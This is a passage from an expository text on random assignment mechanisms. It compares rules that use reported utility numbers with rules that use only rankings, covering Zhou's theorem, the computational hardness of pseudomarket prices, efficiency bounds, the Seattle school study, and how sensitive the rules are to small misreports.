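### Zhou's theorem

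Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that with three or more people, no rule is strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric, where symmetric means that people who report the same numbers get the same expected utility. So making the pseudomarket strategy-proof in small groups would mean giving up ex ante efficiency or symmetry.

Zhou's theorem is easy to believe for ordinal rules, since the trio shows that equal treatment already conflicts with ex ante efficiency under those rules. The theorem is more informative about cardinal rules. The formula at the end of the first section gives one person a strong reason to report θ truthfully, but the theorem implies that no efficient and symmetric rule for three people can be built from such formulas.

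Every rule therefore fails at least one of the three requirements. The pseudomarket is not strategy-proof, random serial dictatorship is not ex ante efficient, and a serial dictatorship in a fixed order is not symmetric. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem uses a weaker efficiency condition than Zhou's but a stronger equality condition, which also applies to people whose rankings match but whose numbers differ.

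### How hard it is to find the prices

Hylland and Zeckhauser warned that searching for the prices by raising them where demand is too high and lowering them where it is too low may not converge, because demand can rise with the price. At prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0, person 3 buys 0.75 of b and 0.25 of a. If the price of b rises to 0.75, she has less money left for a and buys 0.86 of b. This method always worked in the examples they tried. They also offered a slower algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to clearing the market, though its prices need not be close to any true clearing prices.

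Vazirani and Yannakakis (2020), in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, found a fast exact method for finding an equilibrium when each person uses only two different numbers, such as 1 for acceptable objects and 0 for the rest. They also constructed a market in which every equilibrium involves irrational numbers and so cannot be written exactly as fractions. Its equilibria are disconnected from one another, as in the trio, which rules out standard convex optimisation methods.

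Later work therefore uses approximate equilibria. With utilities between 0 and 1, an equilibrium with error ε may let each person spend up to 1 + ε and may leave her utility up to ε below that of the best lottery a budget of 1 could buy. Each person still gets a total probability of one, and every object is fully allocated. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the lowest price must be zero. With a budget of 1, prices of 1.1, 1 and 0.9 lead to the same choices as 2, 1 and 0, but a person who may overspend by 10 percent can afford any lottery when the highest price is 1.1.

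*Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that even approximate equilibria are hard to find if the error must shrink as the market grows. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. The class includes finding approximate Nash equilibria of games, and a fast method for any complete problem would give fast methods for the whole class. The proof used up to four different numbers per person. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to three, with everyone choosing from 0, 1 and the same fixed value in between. The problem is easy when each person uses only two different numbers.

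Finding an equilibrium is still hard if the organiser allows a fixed but very small error. Braverman and colleagues showed that the problem is PPAD-hard at some constant error if a conjecture about approximate fixed points holds, and OpenAI has since proved the conjecture. In *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) prove that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. They also give a fast algorithm with an error of about 0.0755, down from the previous best guarantee of 0.37. At an error of 0.0755, a person may lose as much as if 7.55 percentage points of her probability had moved from her best object to her worst. Nobody yet knows how much smaller a fast algorithm can make the error.

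These are worst-case results, which a school district may never encounter. Panageas and colleagues cite a fast, exact method by Saeed Alaei, Pooya Jalaly Khalilabadi and Éva Tardos for markets with a fixed number of object types, which suits a city with a dozen schools. Eraslan and colleagues used commercial software to compute equilibria for 964 Seattle students and 11 schools, and for 400 sets of simulated preferences. They also tried a simpler rule without prices, which maximises the sum of normalised expected values among all assignments in which nobody envies anybody. A standard linear program can solve this, although 964 students produce more than 900,000 no-envy conditions. The result may not be ex ante efficient. In the trio, this rule gives the first of the two pseudomarket outcomes.

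Braverman and colleagues suspect that computation is the main reason so few organisers use pseudomarkets. When Budish and colleagues looked for practical uses in 2013, they knew of only one, the division of an estate. The Seattle exercise makes it doubtful that computation is the whole explanation, because organisers also have to get people to report their numbers.

### A truthful rule that wastes some efficiency

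Abebe, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, propose a strategy-proof rule that achieves only a share of the efficient outcome. It builds on an older rule, partial allocation, which starts from the assignment that maximises the product of everyone's utilities. For each person, partial allocation divides the product of the others' utilities by what that product would be if she were absent. It gives her that fraction of her lottery and discards the rest.

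Suppose two people want the same object and care about nothing else. The product of their utilities is largest when each has a 1/2 chance of getting it. Each one's presence cuts the other's utility from 1 to 1/2, so the rule halves each person's chance to 1/4, and half the time nobody gets the object. This reduction removes any gain from misreporting. A person's final utility is her utility before the reduction times the product of the others' utilities, divided by a number that her report cannot affect. It is therefore proportional to the product of everyone's utilities before the reduction, which the rule already maximises if she tells the truth.

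But a housing office cannot leave rooms empty while people are homeless. So the randomized partial improvement rule applies the method to half of the people at a time and gives a random object to anyone left without one.

1. If fewer than four people remain, they share what is left equally.
2. Otherwise the organiser picks half of them at random.
3. The organiser runs partial allocation for this half on all the remaining objects. It counts only each person's gain over a baseline, which is a random draw from those objects.
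4. Each person in the half gets half of her partial allocation. Chances from the baseline bring her total probability up to one.
5. The organiser repeats the procedure with the other people and the chances that are left.

Step 4 never runs out of objects because halving the partial allocations leaves at least half of every object, enough to give half the people their baseline chances. The rule is strategy-proof because a person's report matters to her only in the round in which she is picked. Her report has not affected what is available by then, and her expected utility is the baseline plus half of her gain from partial allocation.

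The drawback is that each person is guaranteed only about 1/11 of her utility in the assignment that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a random object. This is because she has a one-half chance of entering in the first round, where she gets half of a partial allocation that is at least 1/e of the full one.

Even this assumes that she does not lose when other people leave, but she may. In an example from Abebe and colleagues, one person values objects A, B and C at 1, 2 and 0, a second values them at 0, 2 and 1, and a third wants only C. The product is largest when they get A, B and C respectively. If the third person leaves, the second can get C when she does not get B, and the product is now largest when the first two each get B with probability one half. The second person's utility falls from 2 to 1.5. In specially built large markets such losses lower the guarantee further,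 but Abebe and colleagues found none in a large set of experiments. Ordinal rules can do far worse on this measure, as the next section explains. For a very small group, though, the reported numbers make no difference, and the trio gets the equal split.

### Adding up the numbers

*Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal and Ordinal Preferences* (Fisher, 2018) presents the Simple Mechanism, which accepts numerical values for the objects from people who know them and rankings from everyone else.

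1. The organiser takes reported numbers as they are. For a person who reports only a ranking, the organiser averages all the sets of numbers that fit it, weighted by how common they are.
2. The organiser finds the sure assignments with the highest total value.
3. If there are several, the organiser draws one of them with equal probability.

In Fisher's example, Ann values a fellowship in San Francisco at 2 and one in New York at 1. Bob knows only that he prefers San Francisco. If each of his values is equally likely to be 1, 1.5 or 2, then over the cases that fit his ranking, his values average 11/6 for San Francisco and 7/6 for New York. Sending Ann to San Francisco gives a total of 19/6 and sending Bob there gives 17/6, so Ann goes to San Francisco.

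This rule is not scale-free, because Fisher treats the numbers as amounts of money that the organiser can compare between people. In the trio, with normalised numbers, persons 1 and 2 toss a coin for a, and person 3 gets b. If person 1 doubles her numbers to 2, 0.4 and 0, she gets a for sure. Such exaggeration is limited only by the sets of numbers that the organiser considers possible, since people must choose from these.

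Fisher nonetheless proves that truth-telling is nearly optimal when many people compete for a fixed set of objects. If the others report truthfully, the most a person can gain by lying falls below any given amount once the group is large enough. This holds for a weaker reason than in the pseudomarket, namely that a person facing so much competition has almost no chance of getting anything, whether she lies or not. The result extends to a growing supply only if the supply grows slowly enough to keep competition fierce. It therefore suits a few fellowships with hundreds of applicants much better than a school system that has a seat for every child.

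The organiser also has to know how common each set of numbers is. In the online appendix, Fisher suggests estimating this from reports from past assignments, provided that the rule used then gave people no reason to lie.

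## How much is lost by asking only for rankings

In the earlier example, three people have middle values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Any ordinal rule that treats them alike gives each person a one-third chance of each object, which is worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to them. The pseudomarket's first equilibrium gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. All three gain, so the comparison doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. The second equilibrium gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.85, which is better than equal thirds for person 3 and no different for the others.

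The total rises from 1.4 to 1.8 in the first case and to 1.65 in the second. Whether larger groups lose more than this depends heavily on the measure of loss, and theorists have used several.

### What one person can lose

Abebe and colleagues compare each person's utility with what she would get in the assignment that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a random object, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. They then look for the person who does worst by that comparison. A version of their example with four people looks like this:

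| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | almost 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | almost 1 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose three people all rank a first and their reports differ only in the second choice, while a fourth person would take b, c or d. Any ordinal rule gives at least one of the first three, say person 1, at most a 1/3 chance of a. The rankings don't show how much she values her second choice, and if it is nearly worthless to her, her expected utility is at most about 1/3. The Nash bargaining solution gives her a, person 4 object b, and the other two their second choices, so everyone gets a utility of almost 1.

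With n people, the same construction makes one person lose a factor of n − 1 under any ordinal rule, truthful or not. Random serial dictatorship keeps the loss to at most a factor of n, because each person is first in the order with probability 1/n and so gets at least 1/n of the value of her favourite. Abebe and colleagues show that its worst case is exactly a factor of n. The possible loss is therefore limited in a group of fixed size but grows without limit as the group grows. Pycia's *The Cost of Ordinality*, an early argument for asking about intensities, has circulated as a working paper since 2014.

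Abebe and colleagues propose a truthful cardinal rule that guarantees everyone about 1/11 of the benchmark, except in specially built markets where it does worse. This guarantee is better than the worst case of every ordinal rule only when there are 12 or more people.

Aziz, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Egalitarianism of Random Assignment Mechanisms*, divide each person's expected utility by the sum of her values for all the objects, and ask how large the lowest of these shares can be. Suppose one person wants only object a, and everyone else values a at slightly more than 0.5 and an object of their own at slightly less. If the first person gets a and everyone else gets their own object, the first person's share is 1 and the others' are about 0.5. A rule that divides the chances of a equally gives the first person a share of only 1/n. Every ordinal rule does this badly in some market,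 up to a constant factor. For truthful rules of any kind, Aziz and colleagues proved only that the guaranteed share cannot exceed the order of n^(−1/5), which shrinks far more slowly than 1/n. A truthful cardinal rule that protects the worst-off person much better may therefore exist, but the paper doesn't show that one does.

### What the group can lose

Rankings look much better when measured by total expected utility. In *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) scale each person's utilities so that their best object is worth 1 and their worst 0, then compare the sum of expected utilities with the largest sum that any assignment could reach.

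Ordinal rules can still fall far short of the largest possible total value. Suppose 100 people rank 100 objects in the same order, and each values her favorite at 1. Ninety of them care only about the top object. Of the other ten, the first also wants only the top object, the second is nearly as happy with the second object, and so on to the tenth, who is nearly as happy with any of the top ten. Giving each of these ten the object that matches her number produces a total value of almost 10. An ordinal rule that treats everybody alike has to give everyone the same lottery. The ten then have chances of 1, 2, ..., 10 percent of getting something they like, the other 90 have a 1 percent chance each, and the total is about 1.45. In general, with n people and n objects, the share of the largest possible total that an ordinal rule can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

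Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that random serial dictatorship achieves this order of magnitude, and that no truthful rule achieves a better one, even if people report numbers instead of rankings. The second result is surprising, and it comes from requiring the rule to be truthful.

Suppose there are 10,000 people and 100 popular objects. A hundred people each have a different favourite among the popular objects, and the other 9,900 all have the first popular object as their favourite. Everyone values her favourite at 1, the other popular objects at between 0.01 and 0.02, and everything else at almost nothing. The best assignment gives each of the hundred her favourite, for a total value of about 100. Under a truthful rule, one of the 9,900 who reports honestly can expect a value of at most about 0.0004, because she shares a few good objects with thousands of people who submit identical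 reports. If naming object 57 as her favourite would give her that object with probability p, she could expect at least 0.01 × p by lying. She has no reason to lie only if p is below about 0.04. Each of the hundred therefore gets her favourite at most about 4 percent of the time, and the total value for all 10,000 people cannot exceed about 8.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call random serial dictatorship "asymptotically the best", referring only to how its guarantee shrinks as groups grow. They prove that it achieves at least 1/(20√n) of the largest sum and that no truthful rule can guarantee more than 16/√n of it. These bounds differ by a factor of 320, so the theorem does not rule out a truthful cardinal rule that is many times better at every group size.

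With three people, a better one does exist. The rule picks a random order and gives the first person a lottery that depends on her reported middle value θ:

- her best object with probability (6 − 2θ³)/8,
- her second with probability (1 + 3θ²)/8,
- her worst with probability (1 − 3θ² + 2θ³)/8.

The second person then takes her favourite of the remaining objects, and the third gets the last one. The lottery makes honest reporting optimal for the first person, and it is optimal for the others because they face a simple choice or none. The rule always achieves at least 69.9 percent of the largest possible sum, compared with 66.7 percent for the best ordinal rule.

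The rule gives the trio expected utilities of about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.62. All three do better than with equal thirds, but the total rises only from 1.4 to about 1.45, a ninth of the way to 1.8. Most of the possible gain is lost because the rule must sometimes give the first person her worst object to ensure that no one can gain by lying.

### Why the answers differ

The results "a factor of n", "a factor of √n" and "as good as any truthful rule" are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose 100 people all rank the same object first. Person 1 wants nothing else, and each of the others has an object of her own that is nearly as good. If everyone has a 1 percent chance of the shared favourite and the other 99 people otherwise get their own objects, the sum of their values is about 99 out of a possible 100, but Person 1 gets a hundredth of what the Nash bargaining solution would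 give her.

The two benchmarks also lead to different conclusions about cardinal rules. The rule from Abebe and colleagues is truthful, so in the market with 10,000 people it too produces a total of at most about 8. It can still give each person a decent share of her Nash utility, because the Nash bargaining solution has to leave something for the 9,900 people in the crowd and therefore falls well short of the largest sum. An organiser who mainly wants a high total has little to gain from truthful cardinal rules in the worst case, but one who wants to protect individuals with unusual needs has more to gain.

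The eating rule does better on a measure that lies between these two, the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, called Nash welfare. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) proves that the eating rule always comes within a factor of ln n + 1 of the maximum Nash welfare. With 100 people the factor is 5.6. Low utilities reduce the geometric mean more than they reduce the sum, but a large loss to one person still has little effect on it. If one person's utility out of 100 falls by a factor of 100 and nobody else's changes, the geometric mean falls by only about 4.5 percent. For the sum of utilities, the eating rule's loss can still reach the order of √n.

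The same bound limits how much everyone could gain at once. If another assignment multiplied each person's utility by more than ln n + 1, it would also multiply the geometric mean by more than that, which the theorem rules out. Nicole Immorlica and colleagues had already built markets in which everyone could gain by a factor of order ln n, so the bound is tight up to a constant. The waste under the eating rule can therefore grow with the size of the group, though slowly, even if we don't compare one person's utility with another's.

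When people report numbers instead of rankings, the loss does not grow with the number of people. Garg and colleagues also give a fast method that uses the numbers to find an envy-free assignment within a factor of about 1.44 of efficiency, for any number of people. This comparison assumes people report their numbers honestly.

### Seattle

Worst cases come from markets that somebody designed to be bad. The best evidence on an ordinary one is the August 2026 version of the Seattle study by Eraslan and colleagues, which covers 898 students and 11 high schools. (The 2022 version had 964 students.)

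Nobody in Seattle reported utility numbers, so the researchers had to infer them from ranked lists. This was possible because the district's ordinal rule was not strategy-proof. A family had to weigh how much it liked a school against its chances of getting in. Eraslan and colleagues described the method in 2022:

1. They used data on submitted lists, priorities (for siblings and residence) and actual enrolment to estimate the chance of each school that any list would bring a given student.
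2. They assumed that each student submitted the list with the highest expected utility.
3. For each student, they kept the sets of utility numbers under which her list was at least as good as a selection of other lists.
4. They drew one of these sets at random for every student, with all of them equally likely, ran the rules on the result, and repeated this 400 times.

Suppose a student has a 30 percent chance of getting school a if she lists it first, and a 90 percent chance of getting school b if she lists that first. Otherwise she gets school c, which is worth 0 to her. If she lists b first, b must be worth at least a third as much to her as a. If she lists a first, b is worth at most a third as much. A single list therefore gives only a range for b's value relative to a's, and the random draw supplies the rest.

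Eraslan and colleagues then compared the eating rule with four cardinal rules that maximise the same measure of welfare under increasingly strict conditions. The first must respect only the number of seats, the second must be approximately envy-free, the third exactly envy-free, and the fourth must be a pseudomarket.

| Cardinal rule | Mean gain over the eating rule |
|---|---|
| Seat limits only | 0.053 |
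| Exactly envy-free | 79 percent of that, or about 0.042 |
| Best pseudomarket found | 0.002 |

Gains are measured as a fraction of the difference in value between a student's worst school and her best, so a gain of 0.053 is worth as much to the average student as moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from her worst school to her favourite. On the same measure, the mean gain for the trio in the first equilibrium is 0.133, so Seattle's students have about 40% as much to gain as those three people.

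The figure of 0.053 is also an upper bound, because a rule that respects only seat limits gives students many reasons to exaggerate. In 2022 the researchers treated it as a benchmark without truth-telling incentives. The envy-free figure is more useful to a district because, according to the 2022 version, students in a large market gain little by lying under the envy-free rule or the pseudomarket.

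The pseudomarket keeps almost none of the gain because it requires more than envy-freeness. Every student must like her lottery at least as well as anything else the same budget could buy at the same prices, including lotteries that nobody holds, and many assignments with a high total fail that test. The pseudomarket's efficiency doesn't guarantee a high total either, as the trio's second equilibrium shows. The software may also have missed a better equilibrium than the one it found.

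Fisher showed that pseudomarkets, like all rules that ignore how strongly people hold their preferences, can fall short of the largest sum of utilities. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) works out when a pseudomarket does maximise welfare. When it does not, the organiser can do better by offering bundles that mix chances at different objects. These bundles exploit a link between how strongly people prefer one object to another and how much they value the objects overall.

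All these figures depend on step 2, which assumes that families knew their chances and responded to them well. In 2022, Eraslan and colleagues tried a weaker assumption, that students prefer every school they list to their default school and their default school to every school they leave out. Under this assumption, the gain with only seat limits fell from 0.077 to 0.033 and the envy-free gain from 0.045 to 0.022, but the order of the rules stayed the same. The size of the pseudomarket's gain is the least settled result, because in the 2022 version it was 0.016 under the main assumption, eight times the newer figure. With 10 percent more seats, the pseudomarket's mean gain was below zero in some of the 400 draws, so the eating rule sometimes did better.

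Although the envy-free rule did better on average, 22 percent of students in the 2022 version preferred their lottery under the eating rule, while 67 percent preferred their lottery under the envy-free rule and the rest were indifferent. Students who valued their first school much more than their second gained the most, as expected from a rule that responds to how strongly students prefer one school to another. The choice between the two ordinal rules barely mattered by comparison, with random serial dictatorship beating the eating rule by about 0.003.

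A 2017 study of New York by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Nikhil Agarwal and Parag Pathak, cited by Eraslan and colleagues, provides a rough check. It estimated how much students would gain from the assignment with the largest sum of utilities, compared with sending everyone to the closest school. Deferred acceptance, an ordinal rule that respects schools' priorities, achieved 80 percent of that gain, so any better rule, ordinal or cardinal, could add at most the remaining 20 percent.

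In both cities, rankings alone achieve most of the available benefit. Using numbers adds four or five percentage points, which is worth having for a district that can easily collect honest numbers, but the gain is small enough for modest reporting errors to matter.

### Families with something to fall back on

Miralles and Calsamiglia, in *Cardinal Assignment Mechanisms*, object that the gains may go to the wrong people. Many participants in a school or housing lottery have options outside it, such as private schools. A cardinal rule may favour them, because a person with a good fallback loses less if a gamble fails.

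A small change to the trio example shows how. Three families now value three public schools identically, with a worth 1, b worth 0.6 and c worth 0, but two of the families can also pay for a private school worth 0.5. They would choose it over c, so c is in effect worth 0.5 to them. When values are rescaled so that a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, b is worth (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to these two families and 0.6 to the third. All three report truthfully. At prices of 2, 1 and 0, the two richer families each buy a 1/2 chance of a, and the third buys b for sure. The richer families therefore get all the chances of a, even though the third family values the public schools exactly as they do. An ordinal rule would give each family a 1/3 chance of a.

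The defence is that the third family gains too. On the original scale, equal thirds are worth about 0.53 to it and b for sure is worth 0.6. It could have chosen the same lottery as the others but didn't want to. The richer families rise from 0.7 to 0.75. Going back to rankings would hurt all three families, and it would not remove the advantage of having a private school to turn to, since equal thirds are worth 0.7 to the richer families and about 0.53 to the third.

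Ordinal rules that are not strategy-proof can also reward people who have a fallback. Under a rule that fills places from first choices, as Harvard's did in 1977, someone with a safe fallback can list the most popular option first, while someone without one has to list a safer option. So the objection favours strategy-proof ordinal rules over cardinal ones, but has much less force against replacing a manipulable ordinal rule with a cardinal one.

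I think the defence works if the organiser cares only about how well each family does, judged by its own preferences, but not if the organiser also cares who ends up in which school. In the example, school a fills with children whose parents could have paid for a private school, and a city might reject that result even if every family had agreed to it.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

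Adding up utilities raises a more basic difficulty, because the zero point and unit of each person's numbers are arbitrary. The sum in the Seattle study therefore depends on a convention that sets everyone's best school to 1 and worst to 0. This gives every person the same weight, whether she is desperate or only mildly interested. Abebe and colleagues note a similar effect in their benchmark, the Nash bargaining solution. If everyone prefers the same object and is indifferent among the rest, this solution gives them all an equal chance of getting it, even if one person wants it far more than the others do.

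The convention can also react to objects that play no part in the conflict. Suppose a fourth person joins the trio's market, along with a remote flat that she loves and the other three dread. Every efficient assignment gives her the flat. But if persons 1 and 2 value it at −9 on their old scale, rescaling changes their values for a, b and c from 1, 0.2 and 0 to 1, 0.92 and 0.9. Their loss from missing a then appears to be a tenth of what it was.

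*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) addresses both problems. It states six conditions for a measure of inefficiency, including that the measure treats people alike, falls when someone gains and nobody loses, and is unaffected by irrelevant alternatives. Only one measure satisfies all six, apart from the choice of unit. It sets each person's 0 and 1 at the worst and best she can get in any efficient assignment, which leaves out the flat. It then reports how far the sum of these rescaled values falls short of the largest possible sum, averaged over people. For the trio, equal thirds have a shortfall of 0.13 per person.

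On this measure, random serial dictatorship never loses more than about 0.69 per person, and every ordinal rule loses at least 1/2 − 1/n in some market, so no ordinal rule can improve on random serial dictatorship's worst case by more than 28 percent. Even under these conditions, the measure still involves a comparison between people. Treating people alike, together with the scaling, counts a person with little at stake as much as one with a great deal, and a critic can reject the measure for that reason.

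Other critics would go further and reject intensities altogether. Pycia and Ünver (2025) prove in *Ordinal Simplicity in Discrete Mechanism Design* that a rule must be ordinal if it maximises an Arrovian social welfare function, which ranks outcomes for society in a way that meets Kenneth Arrow's conditions. They also show that efficient rules need not be ordinal, so reported numbers may still be useful to an organiser who asks only for efficiency, but not to one who adopts Arrow's standard.

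The objection applies to the Seattle gains and the √n bounds, which add up normalised utilities. It does not apply to the trio's move from equal thirds to the first equilibrium, or to the markets in which everyone could gain by a factor of the order of ln n, because each person there is better off by her own numbers. The pseudomarket doesn't compare people either, since it uses only each person's own ranking of lotteries. But when a market has several equilibria, choosing among them does require comparing people. For example, choosing between 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, 0.4, 0.85 means deciding whether 0.05 for person 3 outweighs 0.1 for each of the other two.

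## Testing a rule for sensitivity to small misreports

The damage from reporting errors depends on both the errors and the rule, and an organiser can examine the rule before anyone submits a report.

### How to run the test

1. Choose a set of reports, one for each person.
2. Change one person's middle value θ by a small amount, such as 0.02, and leave the other reports alone.
3. Run the rule on both sets of reports. Compare every person's lottery, and what each lottery is worth to the person who holds it.
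4. Repeat this for other values of θ, other people and other sets of reports.

A simple measure of the change in a lottery is the sum of the increases in its probabilities. When (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) becomes (0, 3/4, 1/4), only the probability of b increases, from 1/4 to 3/4, so the change is 1/2.

Step 3 covers everyone because an error may not affect the person who makes it. Under the earlier rule in which person 1's θ decides only whether person 2 or person 3 chooses next, her error affects only those two.

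### Cut-offs

The cut-off rule from Ehlers and colleagues, which switches a person's lottery at θ = 1/2, specifies only that person's lottery, so we need to extend it to see what happens to the others. Suppose all three people rank a over b over c. Person 1 draws an object from her lottery, person 2 takes the better of the two that remain, and person 3 gets the last one.

| Person 1 reports | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets |
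|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.499 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| θ = 0.501 | (0, 3/4, 1/4) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1/4, 3/4) |

If person 3's middle value is 0.8, the change in person 1's report cuts the value of person 3's lottery from 0.4 to 0.2. If person 1's true value is 0.499, reporting 0.501 lowers the value of her own lottery by only 0.0005.

Person 1 loses so little because a truthful rule can switch from one lottery to another only at a cut-off where the reporter is indifferent between them. If one were clearly better at that point, people just on the other side would misreport to get it. The reporter therefore cares least about giving her exact number near the cut-off, where a small misreport affects the others most.

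Any rule that offers a person a short list of lotteries has cut-offs, because her lottery cannot change gradually. Rules that maximise a total have them too. In Fisher's example, Ann gets the San Francisco fellowship because she values it 1 more than New York, while Bob's average difference is 2/3. If she had written 1.5 for San Francisco instead of 2, her difference would have been 0.5 and Bob would have got the fellowship.

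### Several equilibria

The pseudomarket can also jump because its set of equilibria can change. In the trio's market, persons 1 and 2 have a middle value of 0.2. At prices of 2, 1 and 0, persons 1 and 2 share a, and person 3 gets b for sure. She will choose b only if it is worth at least as much to her as an even chance of a or c, so this equilibrium exists only if her θ is at least 1/2. The equilibrium at prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0 exists whenever her θ is above 0.2.

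Suppose the organiser always chooses the equilibrium with the highest total value. If person 3 reports 0.51, the total is 1.51 at the first set of prices and about 1.43 at the second, so the organiser chooses the first. If she reports 0.49, only the second set gives an equilibrium. Her lottery then changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75, 0), and the expected value for persons 1 and 2 falls from 0.5 each to 0.4 each.

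Person 3 can gain or lose a lot from a small misreport here, unlike a person at a cut-off in a truthful rule. If her true value is 0.51 and she reports 0.49, her expected value rises from 0.51 to 0.63. If her true value is 0.49 and she reports 0.51, it falls from 0.62 to 0.49. Because of the jump, she can also gain by lying deliberately. With her original θ of 0.8, she would get 0.85 by reporting 0.49 and 0.8 by telling the truth.

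The organiser could avoid this jump by always choosing the equilibrium at prices of 2.5, 0.5 and 0, but persons 1 and 2 would then never do better than equal thirds. Another jump would remain at θ = 0.2. As θ falls past this point, person 3 moves from (0.25, 0.75, 0) to (0.4, 0, 0.6), and persons 1 and 2 move from (0.375, 0.125, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Three quarters of person 3's probability moves, but all these lotteries are worth 0.4 to the people who receive them, so the jump harms nobody. A test that compared only the lotteries would still rate it as the worse of the two jumps.

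In larger markets, the organiser may not be able to choose the equilibrium with the highest total. *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* proves that even guaranteeing more than 175/176 of that total is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in every market unless a standard conjecture in computer science is wrong. The organiser will therefore use whatever equilibrium the software finds, and a slightly different report could lead the software to a different one. For this reason, the test should use the same software, settings and starting point as the real allocation.

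### The scale of the numbers

Ehlers and colleagues' smooth formula gives a person object b with probability θ/2. It has no cut-off, and an error of 0.01 in θ changes that probability by only 0.005. But people report utility numbers, and the rule calculates θ from them.

| Reported numbers for a, b, c | θ | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.5 | (0.438, 0.250, 0.313) |
| 0.02, 0.015, 0 | 0.75 | (0.359, 0.375, 0.266) |
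| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | (0.438, 0.250, 0.313) |
| 1, 0.505, 0 | 0.505 | (0.436, 0.253, 0.311) |

The number for b changes by 0.005 in both pairs of reports. This moves 0.125 of probability in the first pair and 0.0025 in the second, a fiftyfold difference.

Ehlers and colleagues find it unattractive that a tiny change in numbers close to zero can produce any lottery their formula ever gives. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) notes the same thing about every rule that ignores the scale of the numbers. If someone multiplies all her numbers by a smaller and smaller factor, her report approaches zero but the outcome stays the same. Such a rule can therefore be continuous at zero only if every report leads to the same outcome.

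An organiser can avoid most of this trouble by fixing the best object at 100 and the worst at 0 and asking only about the objects in between. An error of one point is then always an error of 0.01 in θ. Asking people to divide 100 points among the objects works less well. Someone who gives a, b and c 35, 33 and 32 points has a θ of 1/3. If she moves one point from c to b, her θ becomes 3/4, and her chance of b under the formula rises from 0.17 to 0.375. Even if she hardly cares which object she gets, this change may matter a great deal to the people competing with her for b.

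### What an error costs the person who makes it

A strategy-proof rule limits how much people can lose through their own small errors. Let v be a person's true numbers and v′ the numbers she reports, and let f(v) and f(v′) be the lotteries she gets by reporting v and v′. The expression v·f(v) is the expected value of f(v) under the numbers v.

1. Her loss from the error is v·f(v) − v·f(v′).
2. A person whose true numbers were v′ could not gain by reporting v, so v′·f(v′) − v′·f(v) is at least zero.
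3. Adding this quantity to the loss cannot make it smaller, so the loss is at most (v − v′)·(f(v) − f(v′)).

Her loss is at most the error in each object's number times the change in her probability of getting that object, added up over the objects. With three objects, a known ranking and normalised numbers, only the middle number can be wrong, so her loss is at most the error in θ times the change in her chance of b. If the error is 0.05, her loss is therefore at most 0.05. With more objects, her loss is at most twice the largest error in any one number.

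In the cut-off example, the limit is 0.002 × 1/2 = 0.001, and person 1 lost half of that. For the smooth formula, the limit is (θ − θ′)²/2, which is also twice the true loss. The pseudomarket is not strategy-proof, so the limit does not apply to it. When person 3 reported 0.51 instead of 0.49, she lost about 0.13, more than six times the size of her error.

The argument puts no limit on how much other people can lose. In the cut-off example, person 3 lost 0.2 because of person 1's error of 0.002. Person 1 has almost no reason to check her number, and person 3 cannot check it for her.

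Mistakes that barely hurt the person making them do not always harm others. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey, describes work by Fack and colleagues on deferred acceptance that allows students to make any mistake that barely hurts them, such as leaving out a school that would never have admitted them. In large markets with strict and known priorities, the assignment stays close to the one that truthful reports would produce. A student who leaves out such a school takes nobody's place. But someone who could have either of two objects and is nearly indifferent between them also loses little by choosing the wrong one, and she may take the object that somebody else badly wanted.

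### The average effect of an error

The cut-off rule and the smooth formula give very different results in the test, but on average a given error moves the same amount of probability under both.

Suppose that people's middle values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each person's error is equally likely to be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, so the average size of an error is 0.025. Ignore the people whose middle values are so close to 0 or 1 that the error would change their ranking.

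- Under the cut-off rule, an error carries a person across θ = 1/2 with probability 0.025, and each crossing moves 1/2. The average is 0.0125.
- Under the smooth formula, every error moves half its own size. The average is again 0.0125.

This follows from strategy-proofness. The limit on a person's loss cannot be negative, because she can never gain from an error, so her chance of b never falls as her θ rises. The extra chance of b has to come from both a and c, since otherwise one lottery would dominate the other and nobody would report honestly to get the worse one. The amount of probability that moves therefore always equals the change in her chance of b. If that chance rises by R as θ goes from 0 to 1, whether gradually or in one jump, the average effect of an error is R times the average size of the error. Here R is 1/2 for both rules. An organiser who wants a smaller average effect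 must make the rule respond less to the numbers.

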